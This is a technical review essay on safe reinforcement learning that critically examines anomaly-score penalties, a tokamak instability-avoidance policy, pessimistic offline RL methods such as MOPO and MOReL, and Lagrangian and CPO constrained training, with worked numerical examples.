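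The severity of these penalties is hard to judge from λ alone. A step that just passes the threshold reduces the reward by about 0.09 in Ant Run, 0.43 in Point Goal and 0.025 in MetaDrive. The MetaDrive penalty is the smallest per step, but about 34 such steps would cancel an average episode's reward there, compared with about 64 in Point Goal and 16,000 in Ant Run.

After training, Kweider and colleagues ran 100 tests of AnoSeqs and of TD3, the same learning algorithm without the penalty. The table gives averages per episode.

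| Environment | Cost, TD3 | Cost, AnoSeqs | Reward, TD3 | Reward, AnoSeqs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Run | 471 | 418 | 1,431 | 1,189 |
| Point Goal | 53.1 | 52.9 | 27.5 | 27.2 |
| MetaDrive | 19.7 | 15.3 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

The best result is in MetaDrive, where cost fell by 22% and reward by about 5%. The drop in cost is much larger than chance variation between 100 tests would explain, but the paper does not report how much the results vary when training is repeated. In Point Goal, cost changed by only 0.2, which is tiny compared with the standard deviation of 17 to 19.

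In Ant Run, cost fell by 11% but reward fell by 17%, so the robot incurred slightly more cost per unit of reward than before. The much cruder change of making the TD3 policy stand still in 17% of its episodes would have done better. If standing still brings neither reward nor cost, the policy's average reward would fall to the same 1,189 and its average cost to about 391.

These figures do not support the paper's stronger claims. Kweider and colleagues write that the method "successfully learns safer policies" and can make any reinforcement-learning algorithm safer. They also say that it increased the reward in MetaDrive, but the reward was slightly lower in the final tests. Some of the claims rest on learning curves, which they say show lower cost throughout training in all three environments. That would be a benefit on a physical system, where accidents during training do damage. From the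 same curves, they report that AnoSeqs had the highest reward and lowest cost in Point Goal, ahead of three established safety methods. In Ant Run, one of those methods, which enforces a constraint on cost, was safer than AnoSeqs but earned much less reward.

Kweider and colleagues also varied the penalty and the threshold in Ant Run. They report that heavier penalties lowered the cost with little change in reward, and that a penalty of 100 gave the best balance. The results were more sensitive to the threshold. They tried 0.0005, 0.00089 and 0.001, and found that as the threshold rose, the learning curves grew closer to those of TD3 without a penalty. The highest value was only 12% above the 0.00089 they chose.

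AnoSeqs trains its detector without examples of accidents, but someone had to recognise accidents to remove them from the data. This was easy in the source simulator, which can report every collision. Engineers with only logs from a real system would need another way to tell which sequences were safe. When collision reports are available, they could also be used to train a risk score directly on safe and unsafe sequences. Kweider and colleagues did not compare AnoSeqs with such a detector, so their results do not show whether discarding the unsafe sequences was a good idea.

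### Replacing the reward altogether

As λ grows, the original reward matters less and less, and in the limit the agent learns only to look normal. Varshneya, Schürmann and colleagues (2026), in *Anomaly-driven Reinforcement Learning*, go straight to this limit. They assume that the designer has recordings of an expert but no record of the expert's actions or rewards. A detector learns what the expert's observations look like, and the agent's reward is a decreasing function g of the anomaly score:

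$$r_t = g\big(\text{clip}(\bar A_t)\big), \qquad \bar A_t = (1-\rho)\, A_t + \rho\, \bar A_{t-1}$$

The second formula smooths the score over time, and ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how much past scores count. Smoothing stops a single odd frame from causing a sudden change in reward, but it also delays the penalty for a real mistake. Clipping keeps the smoothed score between two quantiles. Varshneya and colleagues present both steps as optional ways to stabilise training.

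Varshneya and colleagues' main detector is a masked autoencoder, which hides half of the patches in an image and learns to fill them in. It gives extra weight to moving parts of the image. A second detector, VADClip, compares images with short text descriptions of normal and anomalous events. Both detectors had examples of abnormal behaviour from an agent acting at random. For the autoencoder, the researchers cut objects out of the random agent's frames and pasted them into the expert's frames. These composite images made up 5% of the autoencoder's training data.

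On four simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged figure walk, the autoencoder distinguished expert from random frames almost perfectly, with an AUC between 0.93 and 1.00. On four Atari games it performed close to chance, with an AUC of 0.42 in Zaxxon, 0.48 in Freeway, 0.50 in Boxing and 0.63 in Atlantis. Varshneya and colleagues suggest that Atari screens may be too varied for the autoencoder, and that a larger or better-tuned model could do better.

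They then trained agents on the anomaly reward alone and measured how much of the environment's own reward the agents collected. On the control tasks, these agents did about as well as agents trained on the environment's own reward, and in two of the four Atari games they did better.

The Atari result is hard to explain as learning from the expert. The detector was clearly better than chance only in Atlantis, so at least one of the two successes came from a detector that could not distinguish expert from random play. Varshneya and colleagues conclude that anomaly rewards are especially useful when the true reward is rare or delayed, as in many Atari games. That may be right, since a score at every step gives the agent more to learn from, but in at least one game the benefit must have come from some other property of the score. Perhaps frames that are easy to rebuild happen to accompany good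 play.

A high AUC does not guarantee a useful reward either. The detection test compared experts with agents acting at random, but an agent in training usually performs somewhere between the two. A detector could separate experts from random agents perfectly and still give the same score to a walker that takes three steps and one that takes ten. Varshneya and colleagues report that the random examples were so easy to recognise that the detector gave little guidance on partly successful attempts, which reduced the agents' returns. They recommend adding recordings of system failures to the training data, but most safety applications lack such recordings.

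VADClip also raised many false flags. Its AUC on the control tasks was between 0.83 and 0.97, but its average precision, which measures the share of flags that are correct across different thresholds, was only 0.25 to 0.30 on three of the four. Agents trained on its score still did about as well as those trained on the true reward, so a reward can work despite frequent false flags, provided that better behaviour receives better scores on average. However, these experiments measured success at the task but did not measure how often the agents did something dangerous.

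### A learned penalty in a fusion reactor

The most demanding test of a learned signal in the reward comes from nuclear fusion. A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have lost electrons. High pressure makes fusion more efficient, but it can cause a tearing instability, in which the magnetic surfaces that confine the plasma break and reconnect. The plasma then loses energy and often collapses completely. This collapse, called a disruption, can damage the machine.

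Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, trained a policy to keep the pressure high without causing this instability. They first trained a network to predict the state of the plasma 25 milliseconds ahead. It outputs the normalised pressure β and a number T between 0 and 1, which they call tearability, that rises with the likelihood of a tearing instability. The policy's reward was

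$$R = \begin{cases} \beta & \text{if } T < k \\ k - T & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where k is a threshold that they fixed before training. Below the threshold, only pressure counts. Above it, the agent loses the whole pressure reward and can improve its position only by lowering T.

This formula contains no λ, but it still sets an exchange rate. With k = 0.5 and a pressure of 2.3, crossing the threshold reduces the reward from 2.3 to about 0. A further rise in tearability T from 0.5 to 1 lowers it by only another 0.5. The formula therefore strongly penalizes crossing the threshold, but it does not directly reward keeping tearability at 0.1 rather than 0.49.

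Seo and colleagues used magnetic sensor signals to label each phase of past experiments as stable or tearing, and trained this predictor on both. Its output is therefore a risk score, not an anomaly score. The results show what a reward penalty can do when many examples of the failure are available, so they are only indirect evidence for detectors trained only on normal operation.

The policy trained without access to the reactor. At each training step, the algorithm took measured plasma profiles from past experiments, the policy chose a heating power and a plasma shape, and the network predicted the outcome. When a policy trains from existing records, the predictor may be wrong about actions that nobody has tried. Seo and colleagues then ran the policy on DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego, under conditions that resemble those planned for the international reactor ITER and make tearing instabilities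 likely.

When a conventional controller held the pressure at 2.3, a large instability appeared after 2.6 seconds and the plasma disrupted at 3.1 seconds. The predictor, applied afterwards to the measurements, would have given about 200 milliseconds of warning. The learned policy with k = 0.5 kept the plasma stable until the planned end of the run's main phase. With k = 0.7 the plasma also lasted to the end, but the policy pushed the pressure harder early on, and the tearability stayed near 0.7 after about 3.5 seconds.

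The most cautious policy, with k = 0.2, was the only one of these three to fail. It kept the tearability below 0.2 for five seconds by running at low power, but a large instability appeared at 5.5 seconds. The predictor gave about 300 milliseconds of warning, but the policy could not reduce the heating power because it was already at its minimum. Engineers had set that minimum to stop the plasma from dropping into a state that holds its energy less well, and the training had not included it. Less power is also not always safer, because lowering the pressure can itself cause tearing under some conditions.

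Seo and colleagues conclude that a moderate threshold works best. That is plausible, but they ran each setting only once. Every run in the session before the policy took control disrupted, except one at deliberately low pressure. In some of these runs, the instability appeared before the policy was due to start. Once the policy was in control, two runs disrupted, the one with k = 0.2 and another after an unrelated loss of control over the plasma current. Seo and colleagues call the work a proof of concept.

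They also checked the policy on 1,000 situations drawn from past experiments. When the tearability was above 0.5, the policy's action lowered it in 98.6% of cases, and when it was below 0.5, the action raised the pressure in 90.7%. But the same network that supplied the reward in training predicted these outcomes, so they show that the policy learned to lower the predicted risk. Only the runs on the real tokamak test whether the real risk fell too. The predictions were also sensitive to measurement errors. Changing the measured electron density by 10% shifted the tearability by about 20% on average, enough to move a plasma near the threshold across it.

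### Later work on tokamaks

More recent work at DIII-D moves the risk prediction out of the reward. Farre-Kaga, Rothstein and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting AI for Fusion*, trained a new predictor on 6,050 runs, 1,476 of them with a tearing instability. It estimates the probability that an instability will begin within a chosen period. Its AUC was 0.85, and at a typical alarm threshold of 0.2, most of its correct warnings came more than half a second in advance. When the predicted risk rises, the control system aims microwave beams at the place where the instability usually forms, a response that physicists designed beforehand.

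They tested this in 11 runs. Three runs used the response under conditions that had earlier produced instabilities, and all three stayed stable. The predictor was right in 9 of the 11 runs (82%). In the other two, a different kind of instability appeared first and triggered the tearing, a sequence the predictor could not recognise. Labelled failures clearly help, but a predictor trained on them can still miss a failure that starts in an unfamiliar way.

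Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues (2025) describe the rule in more detail in *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D*. The first microwave source changes its aim when the predicted probability passes 10%, a second when it passes 20%, and so on. Some smoothing keeps one bad reading from moving the beams. An operator can change these thresholds without retraining, whereas the reward-based design required a separately trained policy for each value of k.

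The same control framework, PACMAN, also runs a reinforcement-learning policy for plasma pressure, which sets the heating power on its own within fixed limits on each actuator. Such limits can prevent a bad command, but they can also disable a policy that trained without them, as happened in the run with k = 0.2. Rothstein and colleagues list the 2024 tearing controller among nine applications of the framework, so the later design has not simply replaced the earlier one. The work has since appeared in *Nuclear Fusion*, according to Nuclear News' *PPPL develops framework for unifying tokamak ML control models* (2026).

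Fixed penalties are still used for planning. Wang, Pau and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Plasma Dynamics and Robust Rampdown Trajectories with Predict-First Experiments at TCV*, used reinforcement learning to plan how a Swiss tokamak should reduce its plasma current at the end of a run, when disruptions are common. Their reward subtracts 5 units for each time step, plus penalties for the remaining current and energy. It also penalizes crossing limits on quantities linked to disruptions, with a weight of 1,000 for soft limits and 50,000 for hard ones. The plasma density, for example, has a soft limit at 80% of an approximate physical maximum and a hard limit at 100%. There are two levels because some of these quantities are only weakly related to disruptions.

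At 10,000 times the charge for a time step, the hard penalty is close to a ban. The training simulates many possible versions of each run, and a plan that stayed within the limits in all of them would probably be very slow, so the penalty applies only when the estimated probability of a violation exceeds 5%. Ramirez and colleagues object that a fixed weight does not set a level of compliance. The 5% tolerance partly addresses this objection because it sets the level, and the weight only has to be large enough to enforce it. Wang and colleagues also point out that most practical algorithms for constrained problems turn the constraints into penalties anyway.

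Wang and colleagues' training data included only five runs near the high-performance conditions they were targeting. Under the original plan, the plasma disrupted at a current of about 80 kiloamperes. In the last four runs, which used optimised plans, the current fell below the target of 40 kiloamperes, even though two of them started from a higher current than any comparable run in the data. The improvement in stored energy at the end was statistically significant, but they urge caution because the experiment had only nine runs and conditions inside a tokamak change over time. They also suggest that the fast simulator may matter more than the learning algorithm, since a human expert could have found such simple plans with the same tool.

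One earlier plan stayed within its limits in simulation, but the plasma disrupted when the plan was run on the real machine. A small error in the plasma's distance from the wall had made a vertical instability grow about ten times faster than planned. The training had assumed that the control system would hold this distance exactly. After Wang and colleagues added such errors to the simulation, the plasma remained stable under a new plan despite similar errors on the real machine.

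## Penalties when the policy is trained only from logs

In offline reinforcement learning, a policy learns only from stored logs, as the tokamak policy of Seo and colleagues did. The logs list the state, action, reward and next state at each step, and the logging policy is whatever rule chose the actions. Offline learning avoids accidents during training, which makes it attractive for hospitals, vehicles and factories. It also gives the abnormality penalty a theoretical justification, because the algorithm's estimates are most likely to be wrong for actions that are rare in the logs.

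### Why untried actions look good

The agent chooses between actions by estimating the value of each one, which is the total future reward that follows from it. An agent that can act will sooner or later try an action it has overestimated, receive less reward than it expected and lower the estimate, but an agent that trains only from logs can't test its estimates this way.

Suppose a policy has ten untried actions whose true value is zero, and the estimates of their values have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The policy picks the action with the highest estimate, which will be about 1.5 too high on average. The error also spreads to earlier states, because the algorithm calculates their values from the best estimates in later ones.

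The standard remedy is pessimism. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 survey, describes it as subtracting a penalty that grows with the uncertainty of each estimate. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains the benefit with a single choice between several arms of a slot machine. Let R(a) be the true average payout of arm a, and let R⁻(a) be a lower confidence limit that really does lie below it. If the agent picks the arm â with the highest lower limit, its loss compared with the best arm a* is

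$$R(a^*) - R(\hat a) \;\le\; R(a^*) - R^-(\hat a) \;\le\; R(a^*) - R^-(a^*)$$

The first step holds because R⁻ is below R, and the second because â has the highest lower limit. The loss therefore depends only on how uncertain the agent is about the best arm. An agent that uses its plain estimates can lose reward because of a large error on any arm.

### MOPO's lower bound

*MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) extends this reasoning to sequences of actions. It uses the logs to fit a model that predicts the next state, then trains the policy inside that model as if it were a simulator. The policy may earn a much higher return in the model than in reality.

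Let V(s) be the real future return of a policy π from state s. A modelling error at one step matters only if it changes the average V of the next state:

$$G(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \text{model}}[V(s')] - \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \text{real}}[V(s')]$$

Now imagine a run that follows the model for its first t steps and reality after that. Letting the model handle one more step changes the expected return by the average of γ^(t+1) G(s_t, a_t). Adding up these changes over all steps leads from a fully real run to a fully modelled one, and everything in between cancels:

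$$J_{\text{model}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi) = \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t G(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

Moving the terms around gives the real return as an average over modelled runs:

$$J_{\text{real}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(r(s_t,a_t) - \gamma\, G(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big]$$

Nobody can calculate G, because it depends on the unknown V. But if rewards lie between −r_max and r_max, V can't be larger in size than r_max/(1−γ). Let D(s,a) be the sum, over all possible next states, of the absolute difference between the model's probability and the real one. Then

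$$|G(s,a)| \le \frac{r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\, D(s,a)$$

Finally, suppose that u(s,a) is at least as large as D(s,a) for every state and action. Setting λ = γ r_max/(1−γ) gives

$$J_{\text{real}}(\pi) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(r(s_t,a_t) - \lambda\, u(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big]$$

The right-hand side is the penalised return in the model, so the algorithm can maximise it without interacting with the real system. For any policy, this lower bound is below the true return by at most 2λ times the discounted sum of u along that policy's modelled runs. The learned policy should therefore do at least about as well as the logging policy, since the model has plenty of data on the logging policy's behaviour.

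Only the last step of the argument requires a valid u, but u must be valid everywhere the policy goes in the model, including states and actions missing from the logs, where there are no data to check it. If u is too small somewhere, training will tend to steer the policy there, because the penalised reward looks best where the model is too optimistic and the penalty is too low.

In practice, Yu and colleagues train several networks that each predict an average next state and a standard deviation, and use the largest standard deviation as u. They acknowledge that this "lacks theoretical guarantees". It can also penalise a step that is noisy but that the networks model well. To avoid this, MOPO-style methods typically use the disagreement among the networks' predictions instead, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

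The theoretical weight would be very cautious anyway. For the factory machine, with a maximum reward of 3 and γ = 0.99, λ would be 297. If the model moved 1% of the probability from one next state to another, D would be 0.02 and the penalty about 5.9, twice the reward of the hot mode. Yu and colleagues treat λ as a setting to tune, but tuning it properly requires trying the resulting policies, which offline training is supposed to avoid. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) tuned such settings by performance in the true environment, which they describe as common practice. This is harmless in a simulator, but a plant's owner would have to run the candidate policies on the plant.

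The main test of these methods is D4RL, a collection of logs from simulated robots on which a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100. MOPO beat the same algorithm without the penalty on 11 of 12 datasets. The exception was a dataset that included expert runs of a one-legged hopping robot. MOPO scored 24 there, the version without a penalty scored 56, and a network that only imitated the logs scored 112. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) describes MOPO as often failing to reach expert performance even when the logs contain it.

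A policy trained with the penalty can still outperform the logged runs. Yu and colleagues took logs of a simulated cheetah learning to run and changed the reward to favour jumping. Under the new reward, the best logged run scored 1,809, MOPO scored 4,017, and MOPO without the penalty scored 2,971. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapted MOPO to train policies for real robots.

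### MOReL's halt state

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses a hard boundary instead of a gradual penalty. It classifies a state-action pair as known only if the model's error there is guaranteed to be below a limit α, and as unknown otherwise. When the policy reaches an unknown pair in the model, the run moves permanently to an artificial state called HALT, where the policy receives a reward of −κ at every step. With κ = 3 and a discount factor γ = 0.99, the total discounted reward from entering HALT is about −300.

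Under MOPO, a policy can take a few uncertain steps and return to familiar states if the reward justifies it, whereas under MOReL a single unknown step ends the run. The size of κ also matters. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an equivalent construction with a reward of zero after the halt. This deters the policy from unknown steps only if continuing would earn a positive total, so on a task where every step has a negative reward, the policy would do better by halting.

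MOReL's guarantee also depends on the detector. Apart from errors in the starting state, a policy's return in the pessimistic model can exceed its real return by at most 2γ r_max α/(1−γ)². With γ = 0.99, r_max = 1 and α = 0.01, this bound is 198. Returns can only range from −100 to 100, so the bound is almost uninformative unless the model is extremely accurate. In practice, Kidambi and colleagues train four networks and label a state-action pair unknown if any two of their predictions differ by more than a tuned threshold, but this test does not bound the true error.

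The experiments went better than the bound implies. The return in the pessimistic model never substantially exceeded the return in the real environment, and training was much more stable than with a model that lacked the pessimism. On D4RL, MOReL averaged 64 and MOPO 37. MOReL scored higher on all eight datasets for the hopping and walking robots, and MOPO on all four for the cheetah. A hard boundary may suit the hopping and walking robots better because a fall ends their runs. However, Ni and colleagues report an average of 70 for MOPO on the same twelve combinations of robot and dataset type, so tuning or changes to the datasets may matter more than the choice between a penalty and a halt.

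### An autoencoder penalty on plant-like logs

An early test with logs resembling those of a factory comes from Swazinna, Udluft and Runkler (2020), in *Overcoming Model Bias for Robust Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, MOOSE, trains a variational autoencoder (an autoencoder whose compressed code is random) on the logged pairs of states and actions. Its reconstruction error on the pairs the policy visits in a learned model is the penalty P, and training maximises

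$$w\, \mathbb{E}[R] - (1-w)\, \mathbb{E}[P]$$

where R is the return in the model. This is equivalent to a penalty weight λ = (1−w)/w, so w = 0.5 gives a λ of 1. The justification resembles MOPO's, but Swazinna and colleagues assume outright that the model's errors grow as a pair becomes less likely in the logs.

The MOOSE paper tests its method on the Industrial Benchmark, a simulation with the delays, noise and conflicting goals typical of gas and wind turbines. The 16 datasets of 100,000 steps each were generated with a good, a mediocre and a bad controller, with 0% to 100% of the actions replaced by random ones. The paper reports the 10th percentile of performance across the policies from late in training, because there is no reliable way to pick the best policy offline. MOOSE came first on 14 of the 16 datasets.

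Operators of a real plant would rarely allow random actions, so the three datasets without them are the most realistic. Rewards in this benchmark are negative, so values closer to zero are better.

| Logging controller | MOOSE | Best of the three other offline methods | Ordinary method, not designed for logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | −60 | −60 | −416 |
| Mediocre | −83 | −103 | −960 |
| Bad | −322 | −266 | −326 |

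The ordinary method performed very poorly on logs from competent controllers, which is what overestimation would produce. On logs from the bad controller, MOOSE stayed close to the bad behaviour and did badly, because the penalty can keep a policy near good actions only if the logs contain some. When 20% of the logged actions were random, MOOSE's result improved to −126.

### Geometric Pessimism

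Wanjari (2026), in *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment*, replaces the neural detector with distance. The method describes each logged step by a vector φ that contains the standardised state and the action, and measures the average distance to the k = 10 nearest logged steps:

$$\tilde U(s,a) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_k} \lVert \phi(s,a) - \phi_j \rVert, \qquad U = \frac{\tilde U - \tau}{\sigma}$$

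Here τ is the 30th percentile of these distances in the logs, and σ is the median gap between a distance and τ. Writing U⁺ for U when it is positive and for zero otherwise, the new reward is

$$r' = r - \lambda \Big(2 - \frac{1.5}{1 + U^+}\Big)\, U^+$$

The factor in brackets rises from 0.5 to 2, so the penalty grows faster than the distance. The penalty is 1.25λ at U = 1 and 6.8λ at U = 4.

Wanjari proves that lowering the estimated value by a multiple of the distance gives a lower bound on the true value. The multiple must be large enough to cover how steeply both the true and the estimated values can change, but the true value's steepness is unknown. The proof also doesn't match the algorithm, because it assigns logged steps a distance of zero and therefore no penalty, while the algorithm calculates penalties in advance for logged steps only and penalizes about 70% of them. The algorithm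 adds these penalties to IQL, which already avoids estimating the value of unlogged actions. In effect, Geometric Pessimism trains the policy to prefer common records to rare ones.

On one of three D4RL datasets, the penalty raised the hopping robot's score from 80 to 99 and greatly reduced the variation between training runs. On the other two, scores changed by less than two points. With only five runs per method, the 19-point gain is about twice its standard error. The baseline score of 80 may also be low, because *Beyond Penalization* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports 95 for plain IQL on the same dataset.

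The medical test used MIMIC-III, a database of hospital records, to choose doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis.

| Measure | IQL | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with clinicians, all steps | 68.7% | 64.2% |
| Agreement with clinicians, last few steps | 75.0% | 86.4% |
| Estimated value compared with clinicians' actions | −0.017 | +0.014 |
| Deviation in blood-pressure drug dose | 0.50 | 0.57 |
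| Deviation in fluid dose | 0.02 | 0.05 |

Wanjari concludes that the policy improved on the clinicians' choices without giving up safety, but the evidence is thin. Wanjari estimated the improvement with the policy's own value function, which is prone to errors in offline training. The higher agreement in the last few steps includes patients who died, and both doses differed more from the clinicians' than they did with plain IQL. None of these measures shows whether more patients would survive.

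### Familiar actions can be dangerous

Suppose the factory's operators ran the hot mode on a third of all logged steps. A penalty on distance or reconstruction error would then barely penalize the hot mode, but would still discourage a rarely used emergency shutdown. MOPO's penalty could do better because it targets the model's error rather than rarity, so a shutdown with a predictable outcome might receive only a small penalty. But MOPO's bound is on the return, so it protects against harm only to the extent that the reward penalizes harm. Replacing the reward with a recorded cost, and adding the penalty instead of subtracting it, gives an upper bound on the true cost by the same derivation.

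Imitation keeps a policy as close to the logs as possible. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, collected over 75,000 runs with recorded costs from 38 simulated tasks. Policies that imitated all the runs often exceeded the cost limit, while policies that imitated only the safe runs stayed within it. *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification* (2024) reports the same pattern, on average, in each of its three simulators. In *OSIL* (2026), imitating mixed logs led to both high reward and high cost.

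AnoSeqs relied on a simulator to identify unsafe runs. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) tries to select safe runs using preference data instead of full cost labels, and does not certify a selection when the evidence is insufficient. Filtering can also leave too little data to learn from. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attributes some failures to logs in which high reward came with high-cost actions and there were few examples of the precise control needed near the safety limit.

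*Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) points out that a policy fitted to logs of only safe behaviour can still be unsafe, because it can give some probability to behaviour outside the logs. The paper therefore uses the fitted policy only as a constraint during training.

### Rare actions can be good

Ni and colleagues show the drawback of caution with a two-armed slot machine. The logs contain only plays of the first arm, which pays out half the time. Their ensemble was about ten times as uncertain about the second arm as about the first, so with a large enough penalty on uncertainty, the agent always chose the first arm, however good the second was. Without a penalty, the agent tried the second arm briefly after deployment and then kept whichever paid more. When the second arm was worse, the brief trial reduced the agent's winnings only a little.

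If trying an untested action even once could wreck a factory machine, the risk is unacceptable and average return is the wrong measure. Where failure does little harm, as in a brief trial on a slot machine, the case against heavy penalties is fairly strong. Ni and colleagues' method, NEUBAY, uses no penalty and averaged 80.1 on D4RL's walking, hopping and running tasks, against 83.6 for the best cautious method. Adding a small penalty barely changed its average, while the largest one they tried reduced it to 57.4. The effect varied a lot between datasets. On one set of logs from the hopping robot, a penalty raised the score from 54 to 106. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) also drops uncertainty penalties, on the grounds that they may stop a policy from making full use of its model's ability to generalise.

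A compromise is to penalise only some unfamiliar actions. DOSER, the method in *Beyond Penalization*, adds noise to an action, uses a network to remove it, and treats a large reconstruction error as a sign that the action is unfamiliar. For an unfamiliar action, it then predicts the next state. If that state is familiar and at least as valuable as the state that follows the best familiar action, DOSER gives the action a bonus; otherwise it applies a penalty.

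DOSER averaged 93.2 over nine D4RL datasets, compared with 91.6 when it penalised all unfamiliar actions equally and 92.1 when it penalised selectively without the bonus. The largest gain on any one dataset was about four points, so a uniform penalty from a good detector did almost as well on these tasks. The bonus depends on a learned model and value function, and errors in either could make a dangerous action look beneficial. The experiments measured only task performance, so they don't show how often that happens.

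## Constrained training with a learned cost

Constrained training sets a limit on the expected cost. Instead of relying on a hand-set penalty weight, the algorithm adjusts the weight to keep the policy within that limit. When a detector supplies the cost, however, the limit applies to the detector's scores and not to the harm itself.

Suppose the designer of the factory machine's controller allows flags on 10% of steps. The detector flags 5% of steps in the ordinary mode and 85% in the hot mode. If p is the share of steps in the hot mode, the constraint is

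$$0.05(1-p) + 0.85p \le 0.10, \qquad p \le 0.0625$$

The best policy therefore runs hot on 6.25% of steps and earns 1.125 per step. Only about one step in 700 exceeds 70 °C. An owner willing to accept one dangerous step in 100 could have earned about 1.86 per step, but only with a flag budget of about 39%, which the owner could not have worked out from the flags alone. No policy could meet a budget below 5%, because even the ordinary mode exceeds it.

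### The Lagrangian method

Let J(π) be a policy's expected total reward, J_C(π) its expected total cost and d the budget. The Lagrangian method combines them into one objective:

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; \max_{\pi} \; J(\pi) - \lambda \big(J_C(\pi) - d\big)$$

The penalty weight λ, which mathematicians call a Lagrange multiplier, now changes during training. A typical algorithm repeats three steps:

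1. Run the current policy and estimate its reward and cost.
2. Adjust the policy slightly to increase the reward minus λ times the cost.
3. Update the weight by

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\big)$$

Here η is a step size. The weight λ rises while the policy is over budget and falls while it is under budget. If the policy would stay within budget without the constraint, λ falls to zero and the constraint has no effect. In the machine example, λ moves towards the break-even value of 2.5.

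A large λ can make the policy change too much in one step. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) therefore divides the objective by 1 + λ, which leaves the best policy unchanged. It also uses separate networks to estimate future reward and future cost, because a single network for the combined value would be out of date whenever λ changed.

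### Constrained Policy Optimization

The Lagrangian method is meant to produce a policy that meets the budget at the end of training. Earlier policies may exceed it, which matters if training happens on a physical machine. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduced an algorithm, CPO, designed to keep every intermediate policy close to the budget.

The difficulty is that nobody can measure a new policy's cost before running it. CPO estimates this cost from data collected by the current policy, and considers only new policies similar enough for the estimate to be reliable. It uses the cost advantage A_C(s, a), which is how much more future cost follows from action a in state s than from the current policy's usual behaviour there. The reward advantage A is the same quantity for reward. The update from policy π_k is

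$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[A(s,a)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[A_C(s,a)\big] \le d, \qquad \bar D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_k) \le \delta$$

The averages are over states the current policy visits and actions the new policy would choose there. The last condition defines the trust region by limiting the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the two policies' action probabilities differ.

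CPO solves a simplified version of this problem, in which the reward and cost change linearly with the policy's parameters. It calculates the penalty weight from scratch at each update, so the weight does not depend on earlier violations. It then shortens the step until the estimated cost meets the constraint. If no step in the trust region can meet the constraint, CPO ignores the reward and takes a step to reduce the cost.

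Achiam and colleagues prove a limit on how far one update can exceed the budget:

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\;\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here ε_C is the largest average cost advantage, in absolute value, that the new policy has in any state. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε_C = 0.01, the possible excess is 14. A budget of 10% flagged steps corresponds to a discounted total of 10, so the bound would allow more than twice the budget.

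In experiments, CPO did much better than that. Simulated robots had to run in a circle without leaving a narrow safe zone, or collect apples while avoiding bombs. CPO kept the cost close to the limit in every task, whereas the Lagrangian method often overshot or overcorrected. A four-legged robot trained with the Lagrangian method stayed roughly within the limit until it learned to run after about 350 iterations. The cost then rose faster than λ could adjust. Fixed penalties did even worse on this task. A weight of 1 led to very high costs, and with a weight of 5 the robot never learned to earn any reward.

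Most of these experiments already included a learned risk signal. Achiam and colleagues trained a model to predict the probability of entering an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps, and added this probability to the known cost. The extra margin almost offset CPO's approximation errors. This is a fairly safe way to use a learned model. The added probability is never negative, so errors in the model can make the policy too cautious but can't loosen the original constraint.

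Later work has been less favourable to CPO. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) points out that CPO's approximation errors make it take extra steps to recover from violations, and that the recovery doesn't always work well. Stooke and colleagues cite a comparison on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with hazards, in which simple Lagrangian methods did at least as well as CPO. Researchers still build on the method, though. *ACPO* (2023) adapts it to average cost per step, which suits a budget stated as a share of steps, and *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) starts from the same trust-region step.

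### Why the weight oscillates

The machine example shows why it is hard to keep the cost within budget using the ordinary Lagrangian update. The cost here is the share of flagged steps. Suppose λ starts at 0, the step size η is 1, and the algorithm finds the best policy for the current λ before each update.

At first the policy always runs hot. Its flag rate of 0.85 is 0.75 over budget, so λ rises by 0.75 per update and reaches 3.0 after four updates. Because this is above the break-even value of 2.5, the policy switches entirely to the ordinary mode. The flag rate is now 0.05 under budget, so λ falls by only 0.05 per update. When λ drops to 2.45, the policy runs hot for one update, which raises λ to 3.2, and then spends fifteen updates in the ordinary mode.

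From then on, the policy runs hot in one update out of 16 (6.25% of the time). The average cost over training equals the budget, but no single policy's cost does. If training stops at one of the hot updates, the plant gets a controller that always runs hot. A neural network changes more gradually, so its cost tends to rise and fall in waves.

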